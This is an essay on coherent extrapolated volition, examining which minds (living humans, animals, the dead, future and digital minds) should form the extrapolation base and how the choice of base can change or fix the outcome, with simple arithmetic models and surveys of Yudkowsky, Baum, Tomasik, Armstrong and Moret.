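# Which Minds Count in Coherent Extrapolated Volition, and Whether Future Minds Can Be Included Without Fixing the Outcome

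## How a volition procedure works and why it needs a list of minds

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do if its builders could get it to do whatever they chose. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) described it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, written for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He proposed that the AI work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and act where the answers agree. He thought it should not simply obey what people say they want. He also thought programmers should not write a moral code into it, because they would get parts of it wrong and everyone would have to live with the mistakes.

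That leaves open who counts as "people". The term could cover everyone now alive, every creature that can suffer, or everyone who will ever live. These groups differ enormously in size and might lead to quite different futures. The hardest cases are minds that do not exist yet, because whether some of them ever exist depends on what the AI does.

CEV is the best-known example of a volition procedure, which is any procedure that works out what a set of minds would want under better conditions and acts on the combined answer. That set of minds is the procedure's extrapolation base, or base for short. CEV is only a proposal. Yudkowsky warned in the original document that he might abandon the idea within a year, and a later reference article, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, treats it as much too hard for anyone's first attempt at advanced AI.

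### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and must pick one of two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Fred's decision is for A, but in another sense he wants B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this sense of wanting "volition".

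Yudkowsky uses the term "dynamic" for the computation that gets from a decision to a volition. The AI combines what it knows about Fred, ideally a complete readout of his brain, with what it knows about the boxes, does "something complicated", and estimates what Fred would choose. Yudkowsky does not claim to know what the complicated step involves. He also points out that the name doesn't guarantee anything about what a program computes, since one that replaced Fred with a potted plant and decoded the waving of its leaves could have the same name.

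The diamond question requires one added fact, but other questions require far more. Suppose that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is what code a superintelligence should run. He would need years of education to answer, and different possible Freds would reach different answers. Yudkowsky describes four changes to make in the model of Fred. First, Fred knows more. Second, he thinks faster, which Yudkowsky extends to include thinking better. Third, he becomes more the person he wishes he were. If Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified at himself once the hatred had faded, then his volition does not include the murder. Fourth, he grows up farther together with other people, so the AI models him arguing and changing in company rather than "alone in a padded cell".

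Arbital has a simpler list of three directions for a single person: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, with perhaps some added self-control. It leaves out growing up together with other people, which matters here because that is the only change that cannot begin until someone has specified who the other people are.

Yudkowsky also has three rough measures, which he calls ad hoc, of how much to trust the result. Spread is unpredictability. For example, Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things no one can compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he had none. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to Fred as he is now. At short distance, he would agree as soon as he heard it. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before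 it seemed obvious. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

All three do more to weaken the case for acting than the case for holding back. Yudkowsky gives the example of people's remote future selves having an 80% chance of prizing cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow. He says this may be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

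### From one volition to many

Coherence is Yudkowsky's term for strong agreement among many volitions that show little muddle or spread on the point in question, with no strong disagreement. It increases as more people agree and as they care more, and decreases as more people disagree, though a muddled objection reduces it less. The AI should not intervene where volitions do not cohere. In Arbital's example, people might all want to avoid becoming raw material for a machine that makes paperclips, but never agree about pizza toppings. The AI would then stop the machine and not intervene over the toppings. People's volitions might also not cohere on anything, in which case Yudkowsky wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

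The procedure considers how strong and how clear preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. He gives no formula, but if we simply multiply numbers by strength, the 10% must care more than six times as much per person to outweigh the 60%, or somewhat less if the majority's preference is discounted for being muddled.

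It is hard to tell how firmly Yudkowsky holds to his rules about coherence. In a passage he left in the final version as a sign of unfinished work, he now thinks they suit a society that people might live in but could get in the way of the "initial dynamic", the first version of the procedure, which is meant to determine what should replace it. He wants a sufficiently strong win in the initial dynamic to be able to rewrite everything, without a political compromise. Elsewhere he writes of majority votes among extrapolated volitions, as if a head count were the rule. So the 2004 proposal is fairly definite about what should happen to one mind, but much less definite about how to combine the volitions of many.

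On any version, 60% and 10% are shares of some population. Change the population and the shares may change with it.

### Why the procedure cannot write its own list

Let B be the base, and let V(B) be the answer the AI gets when it extrapolates every member of B and combines the results. In 2004, Yudkowsky's B was humankind, specifically the billions of people then living.

The AI can't work out the right B without starting from some B. Its builders can have it consider who should be in the base, but its answer is V(B) for whichever B it starts from, and a different B might give a different answer. With no B, there is nobody to extrapolate, and V returns nothing.

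Yudkowsky makes the general point that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," using wisdom as his example. Someone with no definition of "flongy" can't work out which definition they would choose if they were flongier. With wisdom, one can ask what Fred would count as wise if he knew more, put the same question to that wiser Fred, and repeat until the answers stop changing, but the chain still starts from Fred as he is. A base also needs a starting point. Yudkowsky lets the output rewrite the procedure, including the base, in a step he calls renormalization. A first list B₀ can then produce a second list B₁, and B₁ a third, but the sequence still starts from the B₀ that a programmer wrote.

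In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute reaches this result by a different argument. He notes that CEV has the structure of social choice, the study of how to derive a group's decision from its members' views. Anyone who sets up such a procedure must first make three choices: who or what to include (standing), how to find out what each member values (measurement), and how to combine those values into one set (aggregation).

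Each choice can change the result. On measurement, Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The annual rates ran from −6%, which makes the future worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing, and much of that range seems to come from how the studies asked the question. CEV is itself one way to measure people's values, and Baum doubts that it is neutral. For example, the philosopher David Benatar concluded after careful reasoning that people should not have children, a view he probably did not hold before he started.

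Baum illustrates the problem of aggregation with a puzzle from the Marquis de Condorcet. X ranks three options in the order A, B, C. Y ranks them B, C, A, and Z ranks them C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a circle. Counting strength of preference, as Yudkowsky suggests, can break the circle, but it requires a way to compare strength between people, and some people hold values that they refuse to trade for anything else. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum (a different Baum) and Marija Slavkovik find that current research on aligning AI with human values tends to rely on combining people's values, often only implicitly.

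Baum argues that designers cannot leave any of these choices to the AI, because each choice determines how the AI would make it. He compares this to elections, where someone always has to decide who can vote on extending the vote. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

The circularity argument seems right that someone must write the first list. Baum also concludes that proposals like CEV do little to resolve the important decisions, but that needs further argument. It would follow if different first lists usually led to different outcomes. Yudkowsky leaves open whether they do, and the circularity doesn't settle it. He says different satisfactory starting points might settle into different stable end states, or might "all converge to essentially the same endpoint".

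### Having a say and being cared about

From here on, a mind has "standing" if the procedure counts its own volition. This differs from someone in the base caring what happens to it. A cow may have no standing and still live well, because enough people with standing want cows to live well.

Arbital relies on this in explaining why CEV leaves animals out. It argues that few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so even a small group that strongly opposed it should be enough to prevent it. The argument is based on a kind of parliament, proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which each party has limited influence and can use a lot of it on the question it cares about most. People who want animals safe would therefore use up influence that they could have used on something else. Arbital considers this fair enough, since the programmers have no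 particular reason to side with them over people who do not care.

The reply depends on the aggregation rule. In a note added to the page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts a correction from Thomas Cederborg. Bostrom's parliament bargains from a baseline in which each member has a random chance of becoming dictator. Suppose that 1% of the members sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For each of the other 99%, this baseline is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1% can therefore demand the whole future in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should bargain from that baseline. A mind outside the base therefore depends both on the people who care about it and on a rule that does not give malicious people that leverage.

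Standing does not guarantee a mind protection either, because it can be outvoted. Its own volition may also be a poor guide to what most of us would call its good. Yudkowsky gives the example of a six-month-old baby, whose mind does not contain the idea that it is destined to become an adult human. That idea, he says, belongs to its parents and its genes. An AI that extrapolated the baby's volition alone might steer it into becoming something else entirely. Other people's wishes for the baby keep it on course to become an adult human.

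Still, minds outside the base get little protection from members who care little about them, and there is reason to fear this for future minds. Baum cites the common finding that people value future events and future generations less than present ones. He thinks that if designers give standing only to the living, future generations will likely get little consideration. Extrapolation might correct some of that neglect, since it is meant to remove errors that people would regret. But only the members of the base would get to decide whether the neglect is such an error.

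### The candidates

| Kind of mind | Does it exist now? | How could an AI learn what it wants? | Does its existence depend on what the AI does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living humans | Yes | From their brains and behaviour | No, though their survival might |
| Living animals | Yes | From brains and behaviour, with much guesswork | No, though their survival might |
| The dead | No longer | From whatever records remain | No |
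| Future minds: will exist | Not yet | By proxy or prediction | For many of them, yes |
| Digital minds: run on a computer | Disputed | Perhaps from their code | Their number does, since anyone can copy them |
| Choice-dependent minds: will exist under some available choices only | No | By proxy or prediction | Yes, by definition |
| Merely possible minds: could exist but never will | Never | By description only | The AI's choices may be why they never exist |

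These kinds of minds overlap. A person born in 2090 is a future mind, probably a choice-dependent one, and possibly a digital one.

Even among living humans, it is unclear who should count. About a quarter of them are under 15, by Baum's figure, and elections routinely exclude children. Baum also asks about serial killers, and quotes Bostrom's worry that "large segments of humanity have base or evil preferences". Arbital counts everyone alive, including very young children, tribes that have never heard of AI, and any frozen patients whom medicine could revive. One reason it gives is that these people will be present in the future that the AI shapes.

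On Arbital's account, animals are left off the first list partly because the programmers could be wrong that animals matter in this way. An entry on that list is hard to take back, while human volitions can add animals later if that is the right thing to do. Animals' extrapolated wishes might also be very strange: uplifted animals could vote to rule as gods over other suffering animals. There is also a political reason, which is that animals are not sponsoring the project and cannot get angry about being excluded. The dead would have far less alien wishes, but they are left out largely because they cannot complain either.

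These reasons conflict when applied to future people. Like Szilard, future people cannot complain today, which is a reason to leave them out. But they will be present in the future that the AI shapes, which is the reason for including infants and uncontacted tribes. Arbital does not treat future generations as a separate case.

Yudkowsky values the "trillions or quadrillions or octillions" of lives to come, but holds that at least some of the key decisions rightly belong to the six billion people alive when he wrote, who will create or become the minds that later rethink those decisions. If one trillion future people were added to the base with equal weight, those six billion would make up about 0.6% of it.

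Nobody can survey or scan people who do not exist, so Baum expects that an AI would need proxies, living beings who estimate what those people would want. A designer must then specify who the proxies are, which raises the question of standing again.

Baum thinks an AI's code might reveal its values with unusual precision, but anyone with the hardware can copy it. Giving every copy of a digital mind an equal vote could let the copies outvote everyone else, while giving them no vote would exclude minds that may be as sophisticated as ours.

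The list becomes unstable when it includes choice-dependent minds, whose existence depends on what the AI decides. Baum's example is posthumans, people altered by technology until they are no longer quite human. If only living humans have standing and they prefer to stay as they are, posthumans may never exist. If posthumans also have standing, their wish to exist weighs against the humans' wish to stay human. "Everyone who will exist" therefore doesn't pick out a definite set of minds until the AI has decided, but the AI needs that set to decide.

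A reader's comment under the Arbital article lists other bases that someone might defend, including weighting people by their present influence and counting every human who has ever lived. The commenter doubts that any of them is a strong Schelling point, meaning an option so obvious that people would settle on it without discussion. In Arbital's view, "the people who are still alive" is such a point.

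### Three senses of choosing in advance

When critics say that whoever picks the base picks the outcome, they may mean any of three things.

The strongest way to fix the outcome is to write it into the procedure. In the notation above, V(B) is then the same for every B, so the list of minds has no effect. Yudkowsky considered a mild version of this, writing in a Bill of Rights first, when a correspondent objected that a majority of extrapolated volitions might trample on a minority's rights. He answered that this would amount to taking over the world, that he would get at least three out of ten such rights wrong, and that "predetermining the outcome makes it a farce". *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes a political parallel in authoritarian states, where elections lend an appearance of legitimacy but are rigged so heavily that the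 leadership always survives.

Choosing the base for its result is subtler. The procedure runs as specified, but the designers picked the base's members because of what they expected those members to want. Baum explains that several bases are ethically defensible, so a team can work out which one will probably deliver what it already wanted and then defend that one on principle. Inspecting the code would not expose this motive, because another team could write the same list for good reasons.

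Yudkowsky would call it gerrymandering to search through acceptable solutions for one that suited the searcher especially well, and he tries to quantify how much searching is tolerable. If plain CEV gave a terrible answer, he would let the programmers try again, up to three attempts in all, which he equates with 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6). Sixteen attempts would be 4 bits, which he regards as far too many. By the same arithmetic, a team free to include or leave out each of five groups besides living adults (for example, children, animals, the dead, digital minds and future people) has 2⁵ = 32 lists to choose from, or 5 bits. That is an upper limit, which the team would reach only if every list led to a different outcome and the team could predict each one.

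His safeguard against this is to test the reasons people give. Dennis, who thinks that he should own the world, may advise the programmers like anyone else, but Yudkowsky says he will delete the adviser's own name from any advice before reading it. Cautious terrorists who had to advise an American atheist on building such an AI could not get him to extrapolate only Muslims, so they would tell him to include the whole world. The test rules out crude favouritism, but it helps less with a list that names nobody and still slants the outcome in a predictable way.

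Even arguments for a wide base can depend on the expected outcome. The forum post *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, which favours a base of only some humans, rejects a base of one person because that person might be a psychopath, a risk that shrinks as the group grows. This precaution is sensible, but it also relies on what the members will probably want. Insuring against disaster and selecting for a favourite outcome differ in degree.

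The weakest of the three is sensitivity to the base. It requires only that some other list B′ would have given a different result, V(B) ≠ V(B′), whatever anyone intended. Yudkowsky grants that his proposal has this property, or something close to it. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," he writes, and the programmers' choices will make huge differences whether they like it or not. He is fairly relaxed about this because so many other things make huge differences too, and even a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might change the course of history.

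Choosing the list of minds is only partly like the bird's chirp. Nobody can predict how a chirp will affect the next billion years, so nobody can use one to steer the outcome. It is easier to guess what adding cattle or a trillion future people to the list would do, and a designer who can guess this will have trouble showing that it didn't influence the choice.

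## How adding or removing a group changes the result

Brian Tomasik's essay *CEV: a utilitarian critique* (2013), which another member posted for him on the forum LessWrong, calls CEV's set of minds "totally arbitrary" and concludes that the output must be arbitrary too. Tomasik asks why the set includes only humans, and not animals, the dead, or "humans that weren't born but might have been". He also asks about invented creatures that want nothing except more paperclips or more suffering. Any choice of which minds to include puts the designers' own values into the procedure.

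Tomasik seems right that drawing the line takes a value judgment. But his conclusion that the output is therefore arbitrary follows only if other lists would have given other results. Picking at random between two accurate thermometers, for example, doesn't make the temperature reading arbitrary. Baum's conclusion about CEV has the same gap.

In the comments, one reader argued that CEV rules out many outcomes whichever minds are on its list, so its output can't be wholly arbitrary. Another answered that for any value system some people hold, you could run CEV on just those people and get their system back. That is probably true, but it matters most if designers can pick any list they like. If they have to choose among a few defensible lists, how much the results differ between those lists matters more.

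Tomasik wanted a reasonable extrapolation of his own values, which would narrow the list of minds to his own. He cares a great deal about suffering, a little about happiness and about nothing else, and he did not want people who would spread life regardless of suffering to have a say in the result. In a later note, he writes that he has become more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV and to compromise between value systems, though he is still apprehensive about what CEV might produce.

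### Ten people and two options

Adding up preferences is the simplest way to see when the list of included minds matters. Suppose the AI must choose between X and Y. It multiplies the strength of each mind's preference by that mind's weight, then adds the result to the total for the option that mind prefers. The AI chooses the option with the larger total.

CEV is more complicated than a sum, but there is some justification for using one as a simplified model. In the discussion under *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a commenter, Qiaochu Yuan, pointed to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Roughly, if each person and the group all choose consistently under uncertainty, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's preferences are a weighted sum of the members' preferences. The theorem doesn't determine the weights or the list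 of members.

Suppose seven living humans favour outcome X and three favour outcome Y, all equally strongly. X wins by a margin of 4. If m new minds favour Y just as strongly, Y's total becomes 3 + m, which exceeds 7 when m is greater than 4, so five new minds are enough to change the result. If each new mind counts half, Y's total is 3 + m/2, and m must be greater than 8, so nine are needed.

In general, let M be the existing margin for X, w the weight of each added mind, and s the strength of its preference for Y. The result flips when

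m × w × s > M.

Removing people works in the same way. If five of the seven who favour X lose their standing, Y wins by 3 to 2.

Members of an added group will usually disagree with each other, and then only the group's net preference counts. If a share q of the new minds favours Y and the rest favour X, all equally strongly, the condition becomes m × w × s × (2q − 1) > M. If 60% favour Y, it takes more than 20 full-weight minds to overturn the margin of 4. If they split evenly, no number of them can overturn it, and if most favour X, they add to X's lead.

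Small additions can't overturn a nearly unanimous base, and additions of any size leave the result unchanged if the new minds mostly want what the old ones wanted. But near-unanimity among the living gives much less protection against very large groups. Suppose all eight billion living people favour X, and a trillion future people, with equal weight, split 51% to 49% for Y. The future people's net preference for Y is 2% of a trillion, or 20 billion, which outweighs the eight billion for X. To keep X, the designers would have to give each future person less than 0.4 of a living person's weight.

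Animals can produce even larger ratios. In the discussion of his essay, Tomasik compares 10 billion humans with 10¹⁸ insects, or a hundred million insects per human. If insects had standing and all opposed a unanimous humanity with equal strength, humans would win only if each insect's weight was less than one hundred-millionth of a human's. Tomasik grants that insects may well not be sentient. But the designers would have to choose a weight, possibly zero, before they could learn anything about insects from the procedure.

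A fixed rule also gives different lists at different times. Tomasik points out that there are many Catholics partly because their church discouraged birth control, and no dinosaurs because of an asteroid. If the three people who favour Y had larger families and became nine, a team using the rule "everyone now alive" would find Y ahead by 9 to 7, though neither team would have cheated.

The sum leaves out CEV's rule that the AI does nothing where volitions don't cohere. Yudkowsky wants it to be easier to counter coherence than to create it, and he would require more agreement for steering the future into a narrow outcome than for ruling one out. He doesn't give a threshold, so suppose for illustration that the AI acts only when an option has at least two-thirds of the total strength. X has 7 out of 10, or 70%, so the AI does X. Adding one mind that favours Y lowers X's share to 7 out of 11,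 or about 64%, and the AI no longer acts. The AI would do Y only if at least eleven such minds were added, since Y would then have 14 out of 21, which is exactly two-thirds.

Under a rule like this, including more groups tends to make the AI do less. That is fine when little is at stake. But if people want to create minds in order to hurt them, an AI that doesn't intervene allows it.

### Selfish majorities and ruling animals

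Yudkowsky worried about this kind of question in 2004. Suppose that only 20% of people are nice, or would become nice when extrapolated. The other 80% might support a rule that anyone with computing power can do anything with it, "including creating innocent sentients and torturing them". The majority would lose nothing under this rule, and the victims would have no say in it. Among the six billion people then alive, 4.8 billion would favour the rule and 1.2 billion would oppose it, a margin of 3.6 billion.

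If the victims had standing, with equal weight and equally strong preferences, more than 3.6 billion of them would be needed to defeat the rule. But they would presumably care much more about not being tortured than most owners would care about being free to torture them. If they cared ten times as much, just over 360 million would be enough. The nice minority could win without the victims only if it cared more than four times as strongly as the majority.

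Arbital has a harsher version, in which 90% of extrapolated humanity would allow people to own artificial sapient beings as slaves. To outweigh the owners, the objectors would need to care more than nine times as strongly. Arbital stipulates that they don't, because the owners value being "God-Emperors" so much that they would win even under a procedure that gives extra influence to minorities with strong preferences.

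Yudkowsky remarks that ordinary selfishness would stop such people from voting themselves into hell. It would do nothing for anyone outside the base, though.

It is hard to say how likely a selfish majority is. Yudkowsky thinks most people probably have some wish to be better, but he calls his intuitive evidence for this worthless. He accepts that his version of CEV allows the bad outcome, and that the 80% might also rewrite the procedure to exclude the other 20%. Arbital later proposed a three-stage check in which the project's contributors could reject the result.

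The example is persuasive only if artificial people can matter morally. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that they could, if they have human-like reasoning and a human-like capacity for joy and suffering. If so, the majority would be wronging minds whose moral claims are much like its own. It doesn't follow that those minds should have standing, though giving them a vote would be one way to protect them.

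Widening the base to guard against the selfish majority could also lead to a bad outcome. Arbital illustrates this risk with a story in which uplifted animals outvote humans and then rule over other animals that suffer.

This is the same problem as the selfish majority, with different members. Widening the base protects the included animals from humans but leaves excluded animals unprotected from the new rulers. To win, the animals would also need more agreement than the story suggests. If cattle want a world that cattle rule and rats want one that rats rule, they prefer different options, and their preferences can't simply be added together. The animals win only if they agree on a world that suits all of them, at the expense of someone who has no standing.

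Nobody knows whether extrapolated animals would want anything of the kind. In the comments on Tomasik's essay, one reader says rats show some sense of fairness, while another thinks an ethics suited to humans would clearly not suit cats, sharks or bees. Arbital presents the story as something that might go wrong, and it seems fair to read it that way.

Arbital also concedes that this kind of argument can exclude too much. If animals can be left out because their preferences are strange, the project's contributors could say that other people's volitions may also contain "some spectacular horror" and extrapolate only their own. To prevent this, Arbital relies on its political reason for the list, that people, unlike animals, can object to being left out. This is a reason to draw the line around living humans, though it may be a weak one from an animal's point of view.

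### Five claimants

A commenter on the Arbital article doubts whether "everyone alive" is an obvious stopping point and imagines five people arguing over the weights. Alice wants equal weight for every living person. Bob wants equal weight for every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weight to follow people's current influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants equal weight for every human who has ever lived. Evelyn, who has many children, wants weight for the people who would have existed in future generations.

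The comment has no numbers, so the ones here are hypothetical. Suppose the ten living people are still split seven for X and three for Y, and one of the three has as much influence as the other nine together. Suppose there are also 30 animals, 25 of them for Y; 20 dead people, 15 of them for X; and 100 future people, 55 of them for Y. Each claimant except Carol gives every mind on the list equal weight.

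| Claimant | Who has weight | Total for X | Total for Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | The ten living people | 7 | 3 | X |
| Bob | Living people and animals | 12 | 28 | Y |
| Carol | Living people, by influence | 7 | 11 | Y |
| Dennis | Living and dead people | 22 | 8 | X |
| Evelyn | Living and future people | 52 | 58 | Y |

The ten living people want the same things in every row. Alice and Dennis's disagreement about the dead doesn't affect this decision. Evelyn gets a different answer from Alice even though her future people are fairly evenly divided, because their net preference of 10 outweighs a margin of 4. Other invented numbers would give different results, and on some questions all five would agree.

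All five proposals would pass Yudkowsky's test of deleting the adviser's own name, even though Carol's and Evelyn's proposals look convenient for them.

A commitment to equality doesn't settle the dispute either. *Utilitarianism: it all went wrong with Sidgwick* (2026), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, discusses the classical utilitarian slogan "each to count for one, and none for more than one". According to the essay, the slogan covered the current population and the children who would actually be born as a result of its choices, but not hypothetical extra people. That rule concerns whose welfare matters, but if it were used to choose a base, the result would be somewhere between Alice's and Evelyn's. Alice, Bob and Dennis could all use the same slogan, since they disagree only about who "each" is. Evelyn must also specify the circumstances in which her future people "would have existed".

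For some minds, it isn't clear how to count them. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) is a survey of experts' forecasts about computer systems that can have experiences. It reports that its designers considered explaining to participants how to tell where one such mind ends and another begins, but decided against it. That is reasonable in a survey, but Bob needs an answer because without one he has no value for m.

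The commenter thinks the usual motive for CEV may be a reason not to use equal weights. If the aim is to get people to cooperate rather than fight over the AI, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break away. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved. But an approach based on who could break away gives nothing directly to animals or future people, who can't threaten to do so.

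Which groups are included can still matter even if a superintelligence creates enormous wealth, because many people have wishes about the world as a whole, and those wishes compete for resources however large the total becomes. The commenter accepts that enough wealth would remove the problem for people who just want happy, normal lives. In the model, these people don't face a choice between X and Y, because the AI can provide both.

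### Whether extrapolation makes the list irrelevant

So far, each added mind has had a fixed preference. A defender of CEV can object that extrapolation is meant to revise preferences. Perhaps people disagree mainly because they are ignorant or haven't thought for long enough, and would want much the same things once the AI had corrected for that. If so, different lists of minds would give the same answer.

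One commenter under Tomasik's essay argues that humans share a complicated evolved psychology, and that some could differ fundamentally only if they had complex mutations that the rest lack, which he considers vastly improbable. He concludes that if we all knew more and thought faster, either all of us would decide to farm animals or none of us would.

If everyone's extrapolated volition converged completely, extrapolating a few people would give the same result as extrapolating everyone. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* suggests extrapolating only Nobel Prize winners, perhaps excluding Peace Prize winners, partly because recording everyone's brain may be impractical. Someone who believes in complete convergence could object that choosing only prizewinners would look unfair, or that the convergence theory might be wrong, but could not expect the prizewinners to choose a different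 future from everyone else.

Complete convergence isn't necessary, however. Return to the ten people with their margin of 4, and add 100 minds that all favour Y at first. X still wins, by 56 to 54, if extrapolation leads 49 of them to switch to X. The required share rises towards one half as the added group grows. If a trillion minds that favour Y are added to eight billion that all favour X, at least about 49.6% of the trillion must switch. So the reply requires only rough agreement, but on every question where the list might matter.

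Tomasik doubts that humans would get even that far on some questions. People have thought hard about abortion and still disagree. Some deep ecologists, who value wild nature for its own sake, have considered how much animals suffer in it and still want to preserve it. He also mentions a very smart friend who wants to spread life through the universe while admitting that this would create a lot of suffering. A defender can always say that these people would change their minds if they knew more, but another commenter objects that one needs some reason to expect that. Still, disagreement among a few thoughtful people today is only weak evidence about what they would want after far more thought than anyone has ever managed.

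Some conflicts between people's desires might also remain even if everyone knew more. A commenter notes that many people want to be more prosperous than their peers. Two peers can both have this desire and understand it perfectly, but they can't each be more prosperous than the other. The argument from shared psychology would show at most that people have the same kinds of desires, and people with the same desires can rank outcomes in opposite ways.

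Stuart Armstrong, in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* (2014), argues that extrapolation may make people disagree more. His examples are a fundamentalist Christian, a total utilitarian, a strong Marxist and an extreme libertarian. From their ideologies, you could predict very little about how they treat people day to day, more about how they vote or give to charity, and most about how they would redesign the universe if they had complete power. Each one's paradise would probably be hell for the others. On this view, coherence becomes harder the more the AI extrapolates, so Armstrong would combine people's present volitions first and extrapolate afterwards.

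One reply was that the AI should model how people would respond to particular situations they lived through, which would leave less room for abstract ideology. Another was that people might converge by compromising, as they seem to have done increasingly over history. Both are plausible, but the second is a different claim, because people who compromise agree on what to do while still wanting different things. The terms of a compromise can also depend on who takes part.

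*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that all humanity shares a hidden goal that an AI could help discover. It argues that people have the "thick and particularistic morality" of their own cultures. If so, the choice of which humans to include would matter too, though this doesn't show that cultures' moralities would still differ after extrapolation.

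Nobody has extrapolated a person's volition, so there is no experimental evidence on how adding or removing a group would change the result. Nearly all humans would probably agree that they shouldn't be turned into paperclips, but they seem much less likely to agree on how many minds the universe should contain, or what kinds. The choice of which groups to include is most likely to matter on these last two questions.

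The choice of which minds to include would stop affecting the result only if every plausible candidate met three conditions. The minds would need to share basic values or be led to the same ones by argument. They would need to reach much the same values whichever arguments they met first. One of Tomasik's commenters doubts this from his own experience, because a particular thought experiment led him to care about simulated people, and he suspects he might not have if he had read other things first. The minds' values would also need to favour the same outcomes whichever mind held them, so that each mind didn't simply want itself in charge.

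For humans, shared ancestry gives some reason to hope for this. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem about as different as two personalities can be, but their brains would look nearly identical, and their minds are similar compared with the full range of possible minds. But this similarity between humans gives no reason to expect the same of minds with other origins.

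A moral truth that every sufficiently intelligent mind had to accept would solve the problem, but Tomasik doesn't believe one exists, and Yudkowsky doesn't think any argument could persuade every mind. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky allows that some arguments might persuade any human with a normally working brain, but calls this "hardly the same thing".

Very different minds may still agree about means. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules are needed to achieve almost any set of goals. It calls this "an objectivity of means, not of ends". Adding minds to the base might therefore have little effect on whether the AI should have accurate beliefs, but it could greatly change what the AI does with them.

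Convergence is least secure for minds that someone designs. A designer could build a mind that wants only paperclips and has no wish to change. More knowledge would make it better at getting paperclips, and making it more like the mind it wished it were would leave it as it was. Designers might instead build minds with humane values or copy human brains, and those minds might well converge with ours, but the agreement would then come from the designers' choices and not from extrapolation. Someone who wanted Y could build minds that would keep wanting Y however long they thought about it, and could use the flip condition to calculate how many they needed.

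## Deriving the list from a moral principle: sentience or being affected

One safeguard against picking or building minds for their votes is to adopt a general rule about which minds have standing before anyone predicts what those minds would want. The designers must then accept whatever list the rule produces. Two such rules have serious defenders. One gives standing to every being that might be sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad. The other, from democratic theory, gives a say to everyone a decision affects.

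### Every being that might be sentient

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023), Adrià Moret proposes Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition (SCEV). The AI would pursue what all sentient beings, present and future, would agree that they want if they had much longer to think in better conditions. Humans, farm animals, wild animals and sentient digital minds would all count, and future beings would count once they existed.

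Moret starts with two bases that hardly anyone would accept, one containing only the chief executive of the company that builds the superintelligence and the other containing only men. After enough reflection, the chief executive or the men might want to treat everyone's interests as equal to their own. Moret thinks we would still reject both bases, because the chance that they wouldn't is too large. Everyone outside the base would then count only as much as the people inside it happened to care about them. A base of only living humans puts every other sentient creature in the same position.

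This argument works well against one defence of the human base, that humans who thought for long enough would look after animals if animals deserved it. Someone who accepts that defence for animals but rejects it for women has to explain the difference. The argument works less well against people who reject the men-only base for another reason, such as that women could object to it or resist it.

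Moret also poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks it is important to keep animals off the list. Excluding them can matter only if including them would change what the AI does, but then animals can't expect the same treatment whether or not they are on the list. A defender could answer that animals' votes might change other things, such as who governs, without changing how animals are treated. That is possible, but it would be a lucky coincidence.

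He expects non-humans to fare worse if the base includes only humans than women would if it included only men. People tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and humans already cause farmed animals enormous suffering for the sake of taste. He asks us to imagine a world in which men had treated everyone else that way, killing nearly all of them before adulthood. We would then have more reason to fear a men-only base, and animals are already in that position. A defender of CEV can reply that extrapolation should correct this sort of failing. It might, but past conduct is some evidence of how much there is to correct.

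### Astronomical suffering

The second part of the case concerns suffering that would vastly exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. Moret describes several ways a superintelligence with a human base might cause or allow it. People who love nature might spread wildlife to other planets, or badly cleaned spacecraft might carry microbes that eventually evolve into animals. The AI might run vast numbers of sentient subprograms to do its work. It might also simulate human history or whole ecosystems in enough detail for the simulated creatures to feel, and some people might want simulations of suffering for entertainment.

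Even if the AI neglected excluded humans and non-humans equally, he thinks the non-humans would be more likely to be victims. Copying a digital mind may take very few resources. Wild animals can go on suffering for millions of years without anyone keeping them in those conditions, whereas human captives would resist, improve their conditions or stop having children. It is also easier to overlook pain in an insect or a program than in a person who can complain.

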